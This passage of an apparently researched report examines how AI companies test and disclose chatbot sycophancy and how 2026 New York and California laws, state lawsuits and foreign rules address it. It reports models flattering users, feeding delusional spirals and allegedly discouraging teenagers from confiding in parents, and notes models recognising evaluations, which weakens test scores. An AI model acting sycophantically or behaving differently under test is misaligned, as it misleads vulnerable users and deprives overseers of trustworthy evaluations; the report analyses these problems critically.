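A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. By Anthropic's definition, a score that high means the model's internal state linked its awareness of the test to a concrete choice. cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't estimate the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. Until it does, a low sycophancy score is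 weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

### What independent tests add

Independent results for 2026 models don't always match the impression from system cards. Anthropic reported a marked improvement in Sonnet 5, but in Shapira and colleagues' tests it gave in to users' suggestions far more often than Opus 5 did. Both findings can be true if Sonnet 5 is better than its predecessor but still poor at factual questions, or if Petri's conversations rarely test this weakness.

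GPT-5.5 did better on delusions in *Lost in Delusion* than GPT-5.4 did in *DelusionEval*, but the two tests differ too much to show that the newer model improved. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison covers the most models, 102, but only their first replies.

Outside testers also struggle to keep up with releases. Anthropic announced *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 eight days later. None of these independent tests included any of the new models.

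### Can a bad score stop a release?

After rolling back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a model's launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

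OpenAI has not said how bad a score would have to be to block a release. Its formal release rules, the Preparedness Framework, apply to three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). For biology, the GPT-6 card gives numerical thresholds, such as 31% on a virology troubleshooting test. For mental health and emotional reliance, it compares the model only with its predecessor, which would reveal a sudden decline but not a level that was always too low.

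Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concerns catastrophic risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's latest card, where the evaluations under this policy cover biological threats and autonomy. Sycophancy affects training decisions at both companies, but no published rule ties a release to a particular score. xAI released Grok 4.1 even though its sycophancy rate had more than doubled.

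OpenAI said in August 2025 that it looked at whether people came back to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that it was useful, but did not judge it by the time they spent on it. According to employees, the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025 had done well on this measure of return visits. People may come back because a chatbot is useful or because they enjoy its flattery, so the measure is a poor guide to which version is better for them.

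After release, companies can study real conversations. In the analysis of personal guidance quoted by Willison, Anthropic used a classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. This is a broad definition of sycophancy. The classifier found a high rate in conversations about relationships (25%), which is more informative than a score from invented conversations. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour wherever the model uses tools, but mainly to catch agents that overstep their instructions.

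Developers can also learn from complaints if staff read them. According to Adler, when Allan Brooks reported his delusional spiral to OpenAI, its support team encouraged him to give bad replies a thumbs-down. A single rating is a poor way to report three weeks of harm, and Brooks recognised the replies as bad only after the spiral ended.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show how hard it can be to withdraw a chatbot that people have grown attached to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

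About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI also made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The version labelled with the date of that change, 15 August, later scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance. A model could therefore pass the company's sycophancy tests and do badly on related tests that the company had yet to write. OpenAI published no scores for the previous version, so it is unclear whether the extra warmth did any harm.

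OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI acknowledged that some of them preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

Some of the people who protested to keep GPT-4o used it for creative writing, and others may have found real comfort in it, so the protests don't prove that the model harmed them. But attachment gives a company a commercial reason to keep a model even when it has a safer one. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. If a company corrects sycophancy in training, some of them will feel this as a loss, and those who pay can cancel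 their subscriptions.

OpenAI reversed its first retirement of the old model in August because customers objected, and retired it again when few of them still used it. Sycophancy is therefore probably easier to correct before a release than after people have become used to it.

### Letting users choose the warmth

OpenAI also responded to the protests by offering more choice. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, including a cynic and a supportive listener. By the end of 2025, users could choose from a longer list of styles, such as friendly, candid and professional, and could adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. Anthropic's constitution also lets users ask Claude for blunt feedback.

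These personality settings make sense if tone and agreement can be separated. One user may want jokes and another a list, but both need to know if their tablets are unsafe to take together. OpenAI said that all four original personalities met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, but it did not publish the standard.

Warmth and sycophancy are difficult to separate in practice, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warmer. Their result concerns training, so warmth settings in an app may work better. Developers could find out by running the same sycophancy tests at every warmth setting and publishing the results together.

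Letting users choose a chatbot's tone also helps only if they know what they need. People who like validation will tend to choose the warmest setting, but they may benefit most from disagreement. A company could let users decide how kindly the chatbot puts things while keeping the substance of its answers the same at every setting. This would fit the Model Spec, and the company would have to train the model to be kind without giving in to users.

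### What outsiders still cannot find out

Readers cannot currently tell from the companies' reports which chatbot is the least sycophantic, because each company uses a different measure. Anthropic publishes an average on a ten-point scale, OpenAI the share of messages that comply with its policies, and xAI the rate at which a hint changes an answer. A shared set of tests would help if it covered praise and personal advice as well as facts, but a single number would not be enough, as Gemini's contradictory rankings show.

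The companies also don't publish results by length of conversation, although they already run long tests. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its new GPT-5 models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but one figure doesn't show whether reliability was still falling when the test ended. It would be more useful to report the same score after 1, 20 and 200 replies, along with the share of conversations that went badly wrong. Anthropic could also repeat its analysis of real conversations for each new model, which would show whether the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice was coming down.

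The most important omission is what developers reward in training. OpenAI disclosed only after the GPT-4o update failed that it had rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. Its description of how it trained GPT-6 Astra mentions reinforcement learning but not user ratings, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI still uses them or how much they count. A developer could fill this gap without giving away much of commercial value by stating whether ratings or return visits affect training, roughly how much weight they carry, and whether anything in the reward penalises unwarranted agreement.

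## What do laws and lawsuits now demand?

From 1 January 2027, New York will ban chatbots from flattering children. Six months later, California will require companies to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children. A chatbot that never made a factual error could still break either law. But neither law requires a company to retrain its model, and neither protects adults whose age the company has established.

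Most American chatbot laws demand less than this. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 states that had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026. Such laws can regulate what a chatbot writes, how a company tests it, or what the company tells users, and an accurate but sycophantic chatbot would fare differently under each:

| Duty | What it regulates | Could an accurate but sycophantic chatbot comply? |
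|---|---|---|
| New York: no "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors | Replies | No, if courts read "sycophancy" as researchers do |
| California: reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children | Replies | Yes, if the company took such measures, or if the chatbot agreed without flattering |
| California: risk assessments and independent audits | Testing and design | Yes, if the company assessed the risks to children and reduced them |
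| Both states: AI notices and suicide protocols | Notice and crisis support | Yes |

### New York's ban on flattery

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill S9051B on 28 October 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans companies from offering 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature to anyone under 18. These features include claiming to have human emotions, encouraging secrecy, and using health or other personal information that the child gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

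The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", although its title refers to companions. That describes ChatGPT and Claude as well as apps that play a boyfriend or girlfriend. The law exempts customer service chatbots, tools that help with efficiency, research or technical problems, and a business's internal systems. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant doesn't qualify for them.

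The flattery clause bars design features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", but the law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Suppose a 15-year-old says she has doubts about the flu shot, and the chatbot tells her about a real allergic reaction but leaves out a reassuring study. By the definition most researchers would accept, the reply is sycophantic even though it is true, so its accuracy would be no defence. A court that took sycophancy to mean fawning praise might decide otherwise.

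The law also doesn't make clear when a reply becomes a design feature. It applies if the feature produces flattery "at any point" in an interaction, which suggests one reply could be enough. A company might answer that an occasional lapse is a mistake, not part of the design. The attorney general might respond that a habit instilled in training is part of the design whether or not anyone intended it. OLMo 3, for example, learned to give in to users from preference data that did not reward agreement. The clause doesn't mention intent, so the attorney general's reading seems at least as natural.

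Another clause bars replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. Together, the two clauses leave few ways to give feedback on a teenager's short story. "This is stunning" may be flattery and "I think the plot has a hole" may be a personal opinion, but "The plot has a hole" is neither. A company can therefore obey both clauses while its chatbot still gives honest criticism, but it has to control the chatbot's phrasing as well as its judgement.

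### How the clause became broader

The first version of the bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), introduced in January, was more lenient about flattery. It barred only replies that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". It would probably have allowed a chatbot to praise a bad short story, since that endangers nobody, but not to confirm a suicidal teenager's belief that nobody cared about him.

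The New York State Senate's amended version of the bill dropped the comparison with safety, and the enacted version kept this broader prohibition. The amendment also removed a ban on the pronouns "I", "my" and "me". It removed the right of injured people to sue as well, so only one official can enforce the prohibition.

The enacted flattery clause is broader than some news coverage suggests. Gioino (2026), in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, describes it as covering people-pleasing replies built to keep children engaged, but the clause doesn't require that purpose. A different clause deals with replies that put engagement ahead of a chatbot's safety guardrails.

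### Who has to comply, and how

The duty falls on the operator, the business that provides the chatbot to users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models and also operate chatbots. A small company that rents a model from one of them is an operator too, but it usually cannot retrain the model, so it would have to rely on a system prompt, a filter or a different model. The first version of the bill would have let injured users sue the developer as well.

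The law sets no acceptable rate of flattery, which makes literal compliance very hard. Even when told to put accuracy first, GPT-5.4-mini sided with users on more than half of the opinion questions in Naveed and Fain's test. Some of that agreement may have been deserved, but nobody could rule out that some of it was sycophantic. Retraining hasn't eliminated sycophancy either. In practice, much will depend on which cases the attorney general brings.

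She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. Forty flattering replies to one child could cost the company $1 million if each reply counts, or $25,000 if each child does. A court can also order damages, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That last remedy targets how the company got its data, so it would not automatically apply to a model whose only fault was sycophancy.

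The bill's sponsors wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Common Sense Media fact sheet supporting the bill. James's office can also issue rules under the law, and it could use them to define sycophancy, name a test and explain how it will count violations.

The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the barred features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method and whom it does not know to be minors. An adult who refuses the check should therefore get the version without flattery, while one who passes can be flattered as much as before. Until the state's age-check rules take effect, the company can accept a user's word about her age only if she says she is under 18. It must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't depend on government identification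 or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information immediately after the check.

### California's test of proportion

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Its main duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

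*SB 1119* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. This wording is easier to apply than New York's. A tutor can tell a child she did very well if she did, but calling a story with a plot hole "stunning" is disproportionate.

But the clause covers much less of what researchers call sycophancy. California's flattery clause would allow a chatbot to politely switch its answer from Australia to Greenland, or to tell a doubtful teenager about an allergic reaction and omit the reassuring study, because neither response praises anyone. New York's clause might prohibit both. Other clauses address parts of social sycophancy, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or claiming to understand her because of a special relationship.

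California law also requires only reasonable measures. A company that tested for flattery, trained against it and fixed problems as they appeared could have a good defence even if some replies still flattered children. A company that relied on a well-tested system prompt might have one too. The law therefore gives companies a reason to find out what works, but lets them choose the method.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm. Under that standard, a company could have taken every reasonable precaution and still have had to withdraw its chatbot from children.

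SB 1119 had much wider support. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 in the final votes, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI also supported it. In April, business groups had opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, though their letter to senators, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called it an important step in the right direction.

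### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company covered by SB 1119 must assess its risks to children and document what it did to reduce them. It must report the results of its tests, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.

These duties would probably have applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 if the law had been in force, because the update materially changed how the model behaved. But the required assessment might not have revealed the update's sycophancy. It has to cover certain harms to children, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. Sycophancy is not on that list, so a company only has to examine it as a possible cause of the listed harms. OpenAI could have assessed self-harm and sexual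 content thoroughly and still missed a general increase in agreeableness.

An assessment is more likely to detect accurate but sycophantic replies if it uses long conversations. A chatbot may encourage a lonely 14-year-old to withdraw from her friends without making a false statement or giving any single reply that looks dangerous. A tester who reads 100 replies in sequence could notice the pattern. SB 1119 does not specify how long the test conversations must be.

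Independent auditors will check whether companies have followed the law, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The public will not see the reports. The attorney general can request one for cause but must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed punitive damages, required every report to go to the attorney general within 90 days, and required a public summary each year from 2028 (CalMatters, 2026). Without that summary, parents will have to rely on a "high-level description" of safety measures that each company publishes itself.

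Public prosecutors can enforce SB 1119, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, which a child in New York cannot do under S9051B. Unless a parent changes the settings, SB 1119 also requires memory of past conversations to be off and limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Shorter sessions may reduce the risk of a spiral, but they don't make the replies less sycophantic.

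Companies that cannot tell a user's age from device or app store signals can instead give all users the children's protections, which could bring some benefit to adults. But the law applies only to companion chatbots, as defined in California's earlier law, SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says it is uncertain to what extent that definition covers general-purpose chatbots. Since children also confide in those, this uncertainty could matter more than the exact wording of the flattery clause.

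### Notices that leave the replies alone

SB 243, which California passed in 2025, is mainly about notice and crisis support. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them. Companies must also remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, according to a copy of the law from the law firm Sidley. SB 1119 replaces SB 243's provisions specific to minors with its own.

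New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service, as set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

A sycophantic chatbot can comply with all of these rules. ChatGPT could have reminded Allan Brooks every three hours that it was an AI and gone on telling him that his mathematics would change the world. A conversation about pi would not have triggered a suicide protocol. The rules may save lives in a crisis, but they don't require a chatbot to be accurate or impartial. Warnings also have little effect on a user who still underestimates how often the chatbot flatters her.

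### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, more than 40 state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They treated flattery and false or misleading statements as related problems that both needed correcting, so a company could not have satisfied them by improving accuracy alone.

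The attorneys general wanted companies to test models for these outputs before release and to let independent auditors publish findings without the company's approval. They also wanted companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional replies, much as they would after a data breach. Such a notice could be more useful than a general warning, because users would learn which of their conversations to doubt. Sending these notices would require companies to detect sycophancy reliably across millions of private chats.

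The attorneys general's letter creates no new legal duty, but they gave companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to its measures and warned that harmful outputs might already violate state laws. SB 1119 later adopted testing and audits, but not the publication of findings.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. Levy reports that the eight accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

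In one of the October suits Gioino describes, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches users in suicide and in violence against others. In another, Arizona alleges that it presses teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

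If these allegations are right, greater accuracy would fix only some of the problems. Correct medical information would address part of Iowa's complaint. But a chatbot can still encourage paranoia by supporting a suspicion with real facts, as the factual sycophant does with the flu shot. Advice not to tell one's parents may contain no factual claim.

Consumer protection laws generally forbid deceptive practices, and many also forbid unfair ones. In a deception case, a state compares what a company told customers with what it sold them. OpenAI's published rule that its assistant should not flatter users could therefore become evidence against the company if a state showed that it knew its model flattered them. This gives companies an awkward incentive to promise nothing about sycophancy, since a state would then have less evidence of deception. An unfairness claim doesn't depend on a promise,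 but the state has to show that the product caused serious harm.

### Sycophancy as a design defect

Private lawsuits challenge chatbot design more directly. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company deliberately built GPT-4o to foster dependence, partly by making it more sycophantic. According to Gioino, they also allege that ChatGPT brought up suicide 12 times as often as their son did. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

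In November 2025, seven more suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Brooks filed one of them. Michael Lines, whose chat logs show ChatGPT dismissing his worry that he was delusional, is also suing.

California courts can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused an injury, the company has to justify the design, and the court considers whether a safer one was feasible. GPT-5 scored much lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that a less agreeable model was feasible. OpenAI could reply that the training method was not available when it released GPT-4o, or that warmth had benefits the score does not measure.

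Accuracy would not settle such a case, because a chatbot's design can be dangerous even if all its statements are true. Causation is the harder issue, because a plaintiff has to show that the chatbot's agreeableness contributed to the injury, and many people in the known cases were already ill, isolated or short of sleep. A jury may also find it hard to tell whether ChatGPT's flattery or its false statements harmed a user.

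Whether a chatbot is a product is also disputed. In a case over a teenager who died after using Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Sycophancy involves both, because the tendency to agree comes from how the company built the model but does harm only through the words the model writes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

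### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

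True statements can be manipulative, so accuracy is not a full defence here either. But ordinary sycophancy would rarely meet all these conditions. For example, the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was slanted towards its users but did not push them into more extreme choices. A delusional spiral that cost someone his savings would come much closer to meeting them. Even then, the company could argue that it had not purposely used a manipulative technique, because the flattery was an unintended result of training.

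China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. The draft barred companies from designing chatbots with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Like the design-defect suits, the rule on design goals concerns what a company set out to build, so a company whose chatbot became sycophantic by accident might still comply.

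### Objections to the new laws

The most common complaint about New York's law is that it is vague. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Researchers would also struggle to draw that line. The experts Ye and colleagues surveyed readily called it sycophantic to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but they were almost neutral on whether deferential language was sycophantic. A company could be fairly sure that the Greenland exchange broke the law but not know whether a polite tone did.

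Unclear rules with large penalties may also make chatbots worse. New York penalises unwarranted praise but not unwarranted criticism, so the easiest way for a company to avoid a fine is to have its chatbot praise nobody, even a child who has just solved a difficult problem. The attorney general could reduce this danger by issuing rules that adopt California's test of proportion, or that count only agreement that the facts don't support.

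The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, made a longer list of objections to earlier versions of the bill. It warned that the ban on personal opinions would catch a tutor that wrote "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also objected to the ban on first-person pronouns, individuals' right to sue, and the lack of an exemption for education or a chance to fix a violation before paying for it. It did not criticize the flattery clause in detail.

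The legislature addressed some of these objections. It dropped the pronoun ban and the provision for private lawsuits, and the enacted law exempts narrow research and technical tools. The exemption might cover a tutoring program that can only discuss algebra, but it would not cover a general chatbot that a pupil uses for algebra. Companies still have no right to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

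The Business Council also argued that age checks would burden every adult and expose them to privacy and security risks. The rules on deletion and on alternatives to government identification address part of this, but companies would still have to collect personal information before deleting it. The burden depends on what adults lose if their age isn't checked. Some would miss having a chatbot that remembers their illness from one day to the next, though few would miss the flattery.

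Free speech may be the most serious legal threat to laws against chatbot sycophancy. American courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content unless it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to children, although the state said it was protecting them. In 2025 the court upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but the law has long allowed states to keep pornography from minors and has no similar history of letting them restrict flattery.

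Defenders can answer that the laws regulate product design, and that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. The judge in the Character.AI case declined to hold that it was, at least at that early stage. This defence works better for California's risk assessments than for New York's flattery clause, which applies to particular kinds of reply. A rule about training, such as a ban on rewarding a model for children's thumbs-up ratings, might be easier to defend as product regulation, but neither state has passed one.

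The federal government may also try to override state laws. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

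That phrase could apply to the factual sycophant. If a chatbot tells a doubtful teenager only about the allergic reaction, its output is true, and New York may require the company to change it. Under the administration's theory, the state would be interfering with the truth. The state could reply that adding the missing study would make the answer more truthful as a whole. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Trump's order also said that his proposal for a national law should leave states' child-safety protections alone. New York and California have so far limited their flattery rules to children, which makes the rules easier to defend than if they also covered adults.
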